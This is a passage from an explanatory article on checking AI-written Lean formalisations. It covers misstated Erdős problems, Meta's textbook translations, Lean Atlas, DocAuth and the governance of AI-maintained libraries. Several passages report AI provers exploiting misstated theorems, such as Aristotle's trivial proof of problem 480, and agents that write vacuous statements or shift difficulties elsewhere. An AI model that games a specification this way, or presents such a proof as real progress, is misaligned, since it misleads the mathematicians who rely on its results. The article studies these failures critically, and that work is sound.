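The other discrepancy is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. The paper bounds an integral involving the pressure in terms of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also involves the gradient of that difference, and neither bound easily implies the other. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators that help express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using a norm for which the corresponding fact is easy to prove. The formal result is stronger in one respect, because it holds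 at every moment rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. They don't claim that the proof is wrong, and they accept that the code establishes the headline theorem. Their evidence for the two discrepancies is good. Although they put their suspicions to GPT-6 Astra Ultra in prompts that practically invited agreement, they also traced the arguments through the code themselves and printed the relevant theorems for others to check. They predict similar problems in OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they base this only on a preliminary examination.

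Whether "mistranslation" is the right word depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI says its repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the two papers. If "results" means the headline theorems, OpenAI can reply that a formal proof may use different lemmas. If it means every numbered result, the first discrepancy alone makes the claim false. Bastounis and colleagues compare the paper's estimates with the Lean theorems that most resemble them, but that does not show that anyone intended those theorems as translations. Their warning about the written proof holds under either interpretation of "results".

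#### An argument that no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, using an imagined textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but the passage presupposes that such an n exists. No algorithm can decide whether one exists for every polynomial in a suitable list, even with a device that solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

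A system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its output will miss the difficulty. In one example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n does not exist. But a translation can define n with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem behind this argument rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but it doesn't show that any particular text, such as the paper on Navier–Stokes, is hard to translate. A translator who cannot tell whether n exists could also write its existence as an explicit hypothesis and leave the reader to judge, an option that Bastounis and colleagues do not consider.

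#### Meta's textbooks

Bastounis and colleagues also describe a case in which the formal statements themselves were wrong. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta's paper counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and he found none that was accurate. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote these critics from a forum discussion. The comments concern individual books, so they do not give an error rate for all 26.

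### Misstated Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős posed. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems stated in Lean, includes many of Erdős's problems. Each of these is therefore interpreted at least twice before an AI system attempts it.

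In November 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, appeared to be unsolved. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and had miswritten it in two problem collections in 1997.

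*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the same episode as a misformalisation that went unnoticed until Aristotle exploited it. Bloom's account is more convincing because he knows the sources and found the easier question in Erdős's own writing. On his account, the formal statement was faithful to one text, and the error was in any announcement that didn't mention the other.

Problem 480 is a clearer case of a wrong formal statement. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. The mathematician John Baez, discussing Harmonic's claim that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems", notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting the error. He distinguishes problem 480 from two others that he credits to the system.

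In problem 707, the error was in a statement that people had expected to protect them from mistakes. The problem asks whether every finite Sidon set (a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different) is contained in a finite perfect difference set. In a perfect difference set modulo v, every nonzero remainder on division by v arises exactly once as a difference between two members. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample, then discovered that an older one had been published decades earlier.

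Neither Alexeev nor Mixon knew Lean, so they had ChatGPT write a formal proof of thousands of lines. *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), a forum thread about their paper, records that they felt lucky that Formal Conjectures already had a formal version of the problem. But they found that this version was subtly wrong, because it allowed v = 0. Arithmetic modulo zero in Lean is ordinary arithmetic on the integers, so the formal version also allowed infinite sets, and a counterexample for finite sets did not settle it. Alexeev and Mixon reported the error in their paper. Alexeev tried and failed to formalise the infinite case, and another forum member, Bhavik Mehta, then supplied a proof.

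Such errors often surface when AI systems attempt many open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the DeepMind library, reports that AlphaProof, the company's theorem prover, regularly attempts to prove or disprove the library's entries, and that inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". A prover that works through hundreds of statements will tend to solve the misstated ones first, because they are often easy while real open problems are usually hard.

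Even when the formal statements are sound, counting them can mislead. Another agent attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems from the library and resolved nine. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom trace these nine statements to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Two remain open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other. The seventh, problem 741, depends on what Erdős meant by "density", the long-run share of the whole numbers that a set occupies. That share need not settle to a single value. The agent disproved the version in which it does and proved one that uses the highest long-run value, but the version that uses the lowest is still open.

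### A lemma that was too easy

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an error of this kind in a larger project, a formalisation project on the prime number theorem. GitHub Copilot had translated a written inequality into Lean. The translation compiled and looked right to Terence Tao, who reviewed it. AlphaProof proved the Lean version very quickly. A contributor then pointed out that several divisions were divisions of natural numbers, where 3/2 is 1, so the term n^(3/2) had become n.

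Tao wrote that he was probably at fault for not reviewing Copilot's translation carefully enough. He approved a corrected statement, which removed the existing proof, and opened a new task for the intended inequality. He also said that a person might have noticed the lemma was suspiciously easy, while an automated prover may not.

### Whose error it was

The cases differ in where the mistake arose:

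| Case | What people advertised or intended | What Lean checked | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | The results of a written paper | The headline theorem, by a partly different proof | In the announcement, if it presented Lean as a check on the written proof |
| Meta's textbooks | Translations of 26 books | Statements that critics found inaccurate in the books they examined | With the agents, and then in the announcement |
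| Problem 124 | A problem posed by Erdős | The easier of two versions | Possibly with Erdős; also in any announcement that omitted the harder version |
| Problem 480 | A statement with n ≠ 0 | A statement with m ≠ 0 | With the author of the formal statement |
| Problem 707 | A question about finite sets | No proof of the library's version, which also allowed infinite sets | With the author of the formal statement |
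| Nine Erdős statements | Progress on open problems | Nine formal statements from seven problems | With anyone who reports nine solved problems |
| Tao's lemma | An inequality containing n^(3/2) | The same inequality with n in its place | In Copilot's translation and Tao's review |

In most of these cases, the provers proved the statement their users gave them. Where an agent wrote the faulty statement, as with Meta's textbooks and Tao's lemma, a person or company had still approved or announced it. Tao showed how to answer for such an error when he named it publicly, withdrew the proof that depended on it and set out what remained to be done.

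His error was also less dangerous than the others. Tao expected that it would have been found anyway, provided the project's final theorems were stated correctly, because a later proof would have needed the intended inequality and failed without it. A headline theorem or an open conjecture often has no later proof that depends on it, so a mistake in its statement can survive until someone reads it.

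## How people review statements and definitions

Agents now write formal statements faster than people can read them. Members of the Lean community discussed this problem in September 2025, after an AI system called Gauss formalised the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) asked how anyone could verify a large AI proof. The common answer was to compile the code, read the axiom report and run lean4checker, a program that rechecks finished proofs with the kernel.

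Rute objected that none of these checks shows whether the statement is faithful. He worried about errors in definitions, including Mathlib's, and about code that changes the meaning of a familiar symbol, so that a formula looks right but means something else.

The risk was small for Gauss's theorem because its statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib and mathematicians had known the theorem for a century. But Rute expected such projects to become more common and warned that "human review will be a bottleneck". Tyler Josephson, whose group was preparing to formalise scientific results, expected more trouble in science, where the literature is less precise and projects need many definitions that Mathlib lacks.

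Later projects support the prediction. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalises whole research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared its Lean statements with the 20 source papers and found 21 unfaithful statements in the formalisations of seven papers. Every project compiled without a `sorry`. *EconCSLib* (2026), which presents a Lean library for research on economics and computation, calls checking statements "the key bottleneck for autoformalization".

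Rute suggested copying the main theorem and the definitions it depends on into a small template project, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. People would inspect the template, and software would compare it with the finished code. He also wished for a tool that would automatically list the definitions a statement depends on.

### Trying to refute a statement

In the Hamilton project, a refuter agent looks for a counterexample to a proposed statement before other agents try to prove it. It starts from the assumption that the statement is false, vacuous or wrongly scoped. Chow and colleagues list the weak points it searches: degenerate cases, the endpoints of intervals, families of objects that no hypothesis constrains, missing requirements that a quantity be nonzero, and conclusions stronger than the available estimates support.

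Where possible, the refuter writes its counterexample as Lean code. For the false lemma that every natural number is even, one line is enough:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 2 ∣ n := fun h => absurd (h 3) (by decide)
```

The orchestrator reruns the code before anyone changes the statement, because a language model can invent a counterexample as easily as a proof. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a similar rule. Once a counterexample compiles, the agents stop trying to prove the statement and send it back for a faithfulness review to find the cause of the error.

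Chow and colleagues warn that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence that a statement is true. This is a little too strict, since a thorough search that fails is some evidence, but they do not report how thorough the refuter's searches were or how many statements it showed to be false. A refuter also cannot detect a true statement that differs from the intended one. The easier version of Erdős problem 124 was true, so no refuter could have found a counterexample to it, even though many readers would have taken it for the harder version.

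#### The audit of short-time existence

The authors therefore also audited the finished theorem on short-time existence themselves. They looked mainly for semantic circularity, where an input to the theorem already contains its conclusion. The theorem assumes a closed space of positive dimension and a smooth starting geometry. It does not assume that a flow exists, that the related Ricci–DeTurck equation has a solution, or that any solution is smooth.

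They also explain what the conclusion covers. The Ricci curvature is computed from the evolving geometry rather than supplied as a separate input that could be wrong. The theorem uses a derivative from the right at the starting time because the flow begins there. The Lean function that represents the flow returns a geometry for every real number, but the theorem applies only to times in the interval on which the flow exists. It does not include uniqueness of the flow.

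In the audit, the authors then checked the assumptions inside the proof. One internal theorem requires a strong smoothness condition, and they confirmed that the proof establishes this condition rather than leaving it as an assumption of the headline theorem. The construction also modifies the equation in two places to keep the solution under control. The authors traced the lemmas showing that neither modification affects the final solution.

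The headline theorem states the original equation, so if its definitions are right, the kernel's acceptance already rules out harm from those modifications. This part of the audit therefore tests the authors' explanation of the proof more than the theorem. They found an error in the explanation, the false claim that the proof applies a general existence theorem. They also noted that their formal definition of "strictly parabolic", a property that makes an equation behave like the heat equation, includes a condition at each point but no uniform estimate nearby. A reader might assume more from the name, but the proof doesn't rely on anything more because it obtains the solution from explicit estimates.

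They found no hypothesis that merely restates the conclusion in other terms. This is useful evidence, and they give enough detail for a geometer to repeat the audit. But they were auditing their own theorem, and they checked only one chain of results in the release.

### Working out which declarations to read

Lean Atlas, which Yanahama and Sannai released in April 2026, provides the kind of list that Rute wanted. It draws a project as a graph in which each declaration has links to the declarations it uses. Its algorithm, Lean Compass, takes one or more chosen theorems and finds the declarations whose meaning can affect what those theorems claim. It works as follows:

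1. Start from the chosen theorems.
2. From a theorem, follow the links in its statement and ignore those in its proof.
3. From a definition, follow the links in both its type and its body.
4. Repeat until no new declarations appear, then add every axiom in the project.

People review theorems and definitions differently because a proof cannot change the statement it proves, whereas the body of a definition determines what the definition means.

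A toy project shows the effect. It proves that the sum of two doubled numbers is itself a doubled number:

```lean
def double (k : ℕ) : ℕ := k + k
def IsDouble (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = double k
def half (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n / 2

theorem double_half (n : ℕ) (h : IsDouble n) : double (half n) = n := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  simp only [half, double]
  omega

theorem double_add (a b : ℕ) : double (a + b) = double a + double b := by
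  simp only [double]
  omega

theorem isDouble_add (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsDouble m) (hn : IsDouble n) :
    IsDouble (m + n) :=
  ⟨half m + half n, by rw [double_add, double_half m hm, double_half n hn]⟩
```

Suppose a reviewer chooses `isDouble_add`. Its statement uses `IsDouble`, and the body of `IsDouble` uses `double`, so the algorithm keeps these three declarations. It drops the other three because `isDouble_add` depends on them only through its proof.

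| Declaration | Its statement or type uses | Its body or proof also uses | Does the reviewer need to read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isDouble_add` | `IsDouble` | `double`, `half`, `double_add`, `double_half` | Yes |
| `IsDouble` | – | `double` | Yes |
| `double` | – | – | Yes |
| `half` | – | – | No |
| `double_half` | `IsDouble`, `double`, `half` | – | No |
| `double_add` | `double` | – | No |

If an agent had mistakenly defined `double k` as `k`, every number would count as a doubled number. The theorem would still be true, but trivial. A mistake in `half` could break the proof but could not change the theorem's statement.

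#### Results on six projects

Yanahama and Sannai ran the algorithm on selected theorems from six projects. For each theorem, they counted how many of the project's declarations it depends on in any way and how many remained for review. Both counts include the theorem itself.

| Project | Subject | Declarations before, per theorem | Declarations after, per theorem | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
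| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | Prime number theorem | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson | Convergence of Fourier series | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96.2% |
| Brownian Motion | Random processes | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69.0% |
| FLT, six milestones | Fermat's Last Theorem | 4–31 | 1–16 | 59.8% |
| XMSS | Digital signatures | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27.3% |

The size of the reduction depends on how many of the declarations behind a theorem are definitions. The first three projects consist largely of lemmas used in other proofs, and the algorithm drops nearly all of them. In XMSS, a formalisation of security bounds for a signature scheme, definitions depend on other definitions in long chains, and each link can affect what the final theorem means. The same contrast appears within single projects. In the Fermat project, one milestone falls from 31 declarations to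 one, and another only from 23 to 16.

The percentages can be misleading about how much work is left. A reviewer has at most 22 declarations to read for any of the XMSS theorems. For two of the Carleson theorems, the algorithm removes about nine tenths of the declarations they depend on but still leaves 105 to read for each.

These measurements cover only graph size. Yanahama and Sannai did not time reviewers or test whether the shorter list helps people find more errors. They say node counts are only a proxy for review work. One declaration may take a few seconds to check and another a day. They name a comparative experiment with mathematicians as future work.

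The algorithm also treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as correct and leaves them off the list. For most of the prime number theorems, the list contains only the theorem, because everything in its statement comes from those libraries. The reader still has to know the libraries' conventions. Natural-number division, which caused the error in Tao's lemma, is part of Lean's standard library, so Lean Compass would not have listed it.

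Yanahama and Sannai use the term "aligned Lean code" for code whose propositions and definitions a human scientist has checked for meaning. Reviewers can use the viewer to record their confidence in each declaration. They can align only the theorems they have chosen, so if a project advertises a result outside that set, that result has not been reviewed.

### Statements that people write before the proof

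*Paper2Lean*'s experts reviewed statements after all the proofs were finished, because its agents could revise a statement while trying to prove it. A project can instead have people write and review the statements first, and then bar provers from changing them.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote the Annals Challenge's 50 formal statements by hand over ten months, as they describe in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Each states the main result of a paper published since 2020 in the *Annals*, a leading journal of pure mathematics. They released the statements without formal proofs, and on 17 August 2026 the set went live on LeanEval, a public leaderboard that checks submitted proofs.

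The team first read all 207 papers from the period and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean. They used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could and usually added missing ones to Mathlib, where the community would review them. They then reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. If the paper was unclear, they asked its authors what they had meant.

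After this review, the team ran three AI audits on every file, two with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team prompted the model to look for subtle errors in the statement and its definitions, test special cases, and report any unexpectedly easy proof or disproof. The model could save suggested changes on a separate branch but not publish them, and people reviewed the suggestions afterwards.

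The audits found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 of the 50 files. In seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needs to be true. Most of these omissions were trivial, such as the requirement that a set be nonempty. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials needs n to be at least 3, because it is false for n = 2. In the other 11 files, the mistake was in the team's own formal statement.

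Mathematicians with experience of Lean had written and reviewed those 11 statements, which make up 22% of the set. This is good evidence that careful human review misses errors, and there may be more, because these are only the ones the models found. The team fixed all 11 before release. By 2 October, LeanEval had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had found another misstatement. The proofs are a weaker check than this suggests, because a prover may notice that a theorem is false or suspiciously easy, but has no need to compare a difficult, provable statement with the paper.

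For comparison, the Formal Conjectures library had 3,604 statements on the same date and had accepted 511 corrections of misstatements. These figures show that a public collection can need many corrections, but they do not give an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and others may still be wrong.

Writing statements in advance prevents a prover from weakening them, but the statements still need definitions, which limits where the method can be used. The team drew 47 of its 50 statements from the two easiest of its five levels and none from the two hardest, which contain 74 papers. Browning and colleagues say that theorems in areas such as symplectic geometry are often essentially impossible to state with the present Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the team, announced the dataset on his Xena blog in *The Annals Challenge*, where he challenged provers and also asked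 people to state more of the journal's theorems.

### Linking sentences to formal declarations

Many readers learn what a formalisation contains from its documentation or from a paper about it. Chow and colleagues print selected Lean signatures beside their explanations and link them to the source code. Readers can follow a link to the right declaration, but someone still has to check that the explanation describes it correctly.

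Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, study the related problem of sentences that are true of a function but tell the reader nothing about it. They work with the library of ACL2, another theorem prover, but one example comes from Lean. It is a sentence saying that a function called `canon` gives equal outputs for equal inputs, which is true of every function.

They test each sentence against the function's public interface, meaning its permitted inputs and the type of its result. A sentence passes if it is true of the function but false of some other function with the same interface. They call this property "attribution", which in their work is unrelated to authorship.

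For example, a function might encode a list of characters in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. The sentence "The encoded result is a character list" fails the test because the function's interface already guarantees it. "Encoding an empty character list yields an empty character list" passes because it would be false of a function that had the same interface but always returned a list of one character.

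Their system, DocAuth, applies the test twice:

1. A language model reads the function's source code and proposes formal properties.
2. ACL2 tries to prove each property for an unknown function about which it knows only the interface. If it succeeds, the property adds nothing, and DocAuth discards it.
3. ACL2 tries to prove the surviving properties for the real function, and DocAuth looks for another function with the same interface that makes each one false.
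4. A model turns each property that passes into a sentence.
5. A separate model call translates the sentence back into a formal property without seeing the original. DocAuth tests the new property in the same way and publishes the sentence only if it passes.

The second translation is needed because a model can lose the informative part of a property when writing the sentence. Each published sentence comes with the formal property recovered from it, a proof, and the alternative function that shows the sentence is informative.

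The researchers tried this on 150 functions. Each of three language models produced provable but uninformative properties for about a third of the functions it was tested on. When a process checked only for truth, 82.9% of the sentences it published passed a fresh test that used another model to recover their meaning. With DocAuth, 94.7% passed. Asking a model to judge whether the sentences were informative, instead of running the formal test, made little difference.

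The fresh test still relied on a model to read the sentences. When that model could see only the interface, not the function's code, the share for DocAuth fell to 75.7%, which suggests the model had been using the code to fill in details the sentences left out. DocAuth also published nothing for 18.7% of the documents it attempted.

Jiang and colleagues studied functions, not theorem statements, and did not test whether the sentences help developers. The method also takes the function as given, so if a programmer had defined the encoder wrongly, DocAuth could still publish true, informative sentences about it. A reader who knew what the encoder was for would have to notice the error. DocAuth offers a way to keep prose consistent with code, which is only part of statement review.

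### Can models review statements?

Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier should check the answer while people check the question. He considers it manageable for a person to check only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof. He suspects that people cannot delegate deciding what they want, because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human, but he says he does not know whether machines could learn to do it.

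The human role Miranda describes includes deciding what to claim and checking that the Lean statement expresses that claim. The checking is mostly a comparison of two texts, and researchers have measured how well models do it.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models judge Lean translations of statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%, with a 95% interval of 81.6% to 96.3%). The reviewers agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections, so the rule was too strict in three of the five cases where they disagreed.

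The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, and any two of them agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of cases. In one dispute, a translation stated that a map never sends two different elements to the same place, but relied on the map's type in Lean to guarantee that it also respects multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the translation because it did not state the second property, while the third reviewer and both models accepted it. A project that wants consistent reviews has to settle such questions in advance, whether people or models do the reviewing.

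Strict model reviewers become a problem as translations improve, because people who had to examine each rejection would spend most of their time on sound statements. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a second review attributed only 4 of its 54 rejections to errors in the translation. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers in that second review, so it was partly assessing its own work. Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which supports the finding without relying on a model's opinion.

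A second model gives less protection than it appears to. Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but *Beyond Compilation* warns that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make related mistakes. Comments that the writing agent left in the code can also mislead a reviewing model. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) removes those comments, and one agent then translates the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original. *EconCSLib* places such a translation beside the paper's statement and the Lean statement, and a person records the verdict.

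The Annals audits are the best argument for using models in review, because without the models the team would have released at least 11 faulty statements. Meta's textbooks, which the company checked mainly with AI systems, are a warning against relying on models alone. In the Annals project, models searched for mistakes, and people decided which findings were correct and what to change.

Some of those decisions required knowing what an author had meant. During the human review, the team noticed that a theorem by Alex Cohen did not state that two sets must be measurable, a technical condition that lets mathematicians assign them a size. The team checked with him that he had intended this condition. A model could have suggested it too, perhaps correctly, but Cohen was the person who could confirm what he had meant.

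## Who answers for definitions and interfaces that others reuse

Cohen could confirm what he meant by his own theorem, but nobody has the same authority over a definition that others will build on, because its quality depends on what they need. A theorem can be true and faithful and still be a poor interface. It may be too specialised, depend on the internal data of one construction, duplicate existing work or take too much work to maintain.

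### One proof, three interfaces

The theorems below all have the same proof, and the kernel accepts all of them:

```lean
-- Only as strong as one proof needs
theorem le_ten (a b : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ 10) : a ≤ 10 :=
  le_trans h₁ h₂

-- Tied to the internal data of one construction
structure SearchState where
  bound : ℕ
  stepsTaken : ℕ

theorem le_bound (s : SearchState) (a b : ℕ)
    (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ s.bound) : a ≤ s.bound :=
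  le_trans h₁ h₂

-- General, but a duplicate
theorem le_through {α : Type*} [Preorder α] (a b c : α)
    (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
  le_trans h₁ h₂
```

`le_ten` doesn't help someone whose bound is 11. `le_bound` allows any bound, but a caller first has to build a `SearchState`, including a step count that is irrelevant to the conclusion. If the author reorganises that structure, proofs that use the theorem may break. `le_through` works for natural numbers, real numbers, sets ordered by inclusion and anything else with a suitable ordering. But Mathlib already has it as `le_trans`, so a second copy only makes the library harder to search.

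Agents in the Hamilton project search the project and Mathlib before they add a statement, so they would probably find `le_trans`. If it did not exist, they would write `le_ten`, because their rule is to make each statement only as strong as the proof that uses it requires. A library author would write the more general `le_through`, which takes no extra work here because the proof stays the same. In research mathematics, a more general theorem can need a longer or quite different proof, and its author cannot always tell which generalisation other people will want.

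In a February 2026 Lean forum thread about a hypothetical library of low-quality AI code, Buzzard (2026, *sloplib*) criticised a real contribution, a lemma saying that a polynomial of lower degree can exceed one of higher degree only on a bounded set. The AI system Aristotle had apparently proved it by working through the details for polynomials. Buzzard, writing as a Mathlib maintainer, thought it should follow from a general fact about any two functions where one grows more slowly than the other. The contributor had shortened the AI's proof without looking for that fact.

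Chow and colleagues decline to present some of their internal results as general theorems, but they do offer a general version of Hamilton's compactness theorem, which extracts a convergent subsequence from a suitable sequence of Ricci flows. This public version covers flows on an open time interval containing time zero. The flows in their proof of Hamilton's three-manifold theorem stop at time zero, so the release includes a separate, closely related construction for closed intervals, which the proof uses instead of the public theorem. The proof is therefore no evidence that the public theorem is convenient to use.

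They plan to start with minimal interfaces and generalize stable results later. That is sensible for a project with a single target, but anyone who imports the code in the meantime has to expect changes. They have already removed one layer of definitions around tensor bundles after finding a simpler approach that doesn't need it.

### Who lets new code in

Mathlib handles these problems through human review. Anyone may review a contribution, and appointed reviewers can recommend it to the maintainers, who decide. According to the Lean community's guide, it also matters whether the subject falls within the maintainers' interests, since they may find unfamiliar code hard to maintain as Lean changes. When maintainers admit code, they are therefore also deciding to look after it. Under the guide, the label "easy" is for contributions that need little review, which generally excludes any that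 add or change a definition.

Contributors who use AI must name the tools and explain how they used them. The guide says that bringing code up to Mathlib's standards requires people to understand Lean and write it by hand. It tells those unwilling to learn that their contributions are a net burden on maintainers. This judgement dates from March 2026, before agents had produced some of the largest projects described here.

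Evidence on the review queue is thin. The guide counts just under 2,000 open contributions in September 2025 and promises a review within a few weeks, depending on size. The queue is smaller than that total because it excludes contributions that conflict with newer code or depend on other unfinished work. In Buzzard's thread, Michael Rothgang, who works on differential geometry in Lean, said getting code reviewed had become easier. He thought the bottleneck was now cleaning up nearly finished code and splitting it into reviewable pieces.

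Several projects admit code without a human reviewer. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed one called "merely true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes its rules in full. Any account with an identifiable owner could gain approval, and software would merge whatever compiled without errors, `sorry` or added axioms. Contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work, and anyone who fought over changes would face increasingly long suspensions. Morrison said in February 2026 that the two had never launched it.

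In Tau Ceti, a library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating, people write roadmaps of the mathematics to formalise and rubrics for judging the code. AI contributors write the code, and AI reviewers apply the rubrics, which cover interface design, generality and reuse as well as correctness. Reviewers also have to look for vacuous statements and for difficulties that an agent has moved elsewhere instead of solving.

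Lean Pool (Ilin, 2026) is closer to an archive. It collects completed projects by people and by AI, each with a card that names its authors, source and main results. Each project goes through automated checks and a language model's review before a maintainer oversees the merge. The projects use the same version of Mathlib but are mostly independent, so two of them can define the same concept differently.

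LeanFrontier goes furthest in replacing judgement with mechanical tests. Its software rejects unfinished proofs, unapproved axioms, exact duplicates, trivial theorems and submissions that use too much computing time. Contributors don't have to explain their proofs, and according to the README, "Nobody reads the mathematics before it lands". The software merges accepted work if its author is on an approved list, and otherwise a maintainer merges it based on the same test results.

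These tests can catch a copied theorem, but an exact comparison misses definitions that describe the same concept in different words. Submissions may also state conjectures, which the software tries to prove and disprove with simple tactics. A misstated conjecture would pass if those tactics could neither prove nor disprove it.

| Library | What a contribution needs | Who maintains the code | Who may change a definition | What a user may rely on |
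|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Automated tests and a maintainer's approval | The community | Anyone may propose a change; a maintainer approves it | Definitions that maintainers have approved, in a library that compiles |
| Merely true (proposed) | Automated tests and an approved account | Any interested contributor | Any approved contributor | Code that compiled at each tagged version |
| Tau Ceti | Automated tests and AI review | AI contributors | AI contributors; people can raise issues | Tagged versions that have passed a security audit |
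| Lean Pool | A completed project, automated tests and AI review | Agents, with maintainers overseeing merges | Contributors and agents propose changes; maintainers decide | Projects that compile together on a recent version of Mathlib |
| LeanFrontier | Mechanical tests only | Maintainers, through separate maintenance changes | Contributors may not remove an earlier result | Fixed versions in which every proof has passed the kernel |

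Only Mathlib promises that a person has judged each definition. Tau Ceti's README says that AIs own the code, meaning that they write it and see it through review. The AIs cannot answer for the code, however. The people who write the roadmaps and rubrics can answer for those documents, but a definition can enter the library before any of them has read it.

### What happens after the merge

New versions of Lean and Mathlib often break existing proofs, so even a finished project needs someone to look after it. Ilin counted the Lean Pool projects that failed to compile at each of six upgrades, before any repairs:

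| Upgrade | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

The letters "rc" mark a release candidate, a trial version released before the final one. In four of the six upgrades, at least half of the projects needed repair. Lean Pool assigns the failures to agents, combines their patches and retests the whole archive. The last upgrade in the table passed only after further work, some of it on interfaces that other code used. This is good evidence that agents can keep a large archive compiling, though Ilin runs the archive and does not measure how much of the work people did.

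The merely-true proposal was to delete every file that stopped compiling, announce the deletions and hope that someone restored the files. thequantummilkman would rather keep the statements and replace broken proofs with `sorry`, because deletion could regularly remove large parts of the library. Deleting a definition would also lead to the deletion of every file that depended on it.

LeanFrontier upgrades to a new Mathlib release only if its whole collection still compiles and contains no exact duplicate of anything new in Mathlib. A single broken proof or duplicate theorem can therefore delay the upgrade. This rule protects existing users but may keep them on an old version. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib much more closely. Its software selects a recent version, and AI workers repair the library until it passes every check with that version.

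Code can also disappear for other reasons. Lean Pool removed two projects because one was too small and the other covered textbook material. Tau Ceti's organisers will delete material that interferes with a student's formalisation project. Users who need stability can depend on a fixed version, but then they miss later corrections.

The Hamilton release is fixed to Lean 4.29.0 and the matching Mathlib, while Lean Pool had reached 4.34.0 within a month of the release. A formaliser on the newer version would have to update the code or wait for Chow and colleagues, who say they intend to maintain it. They have taken on some of the same work for other people's code. Their repository has a 57,317-line directory of outside code, including their adapted copy of a formalisation by Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe. Chow and colleagues record which version they copied and what they changed. If Armstrong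 and Kempe correct a definition, the copy will stay as it was until someone updates it.

### The case for human-curated interfaces

A clumsy definition affects every theorem that uses it, and anyone who repairs it may have to revise them all. Proofs are easier to fix, since a maintainer can replace one without changing the statement, so a clumsy proof does little harm outside its own theorem. It therefore makes sense to focus scarce human attention on definitions before other work depends on them. Rothgang said in Buzzard's thread that finding the right Lean definitions is the hardest part of differential geometry, and that he wouldn't want AI to improvise one.

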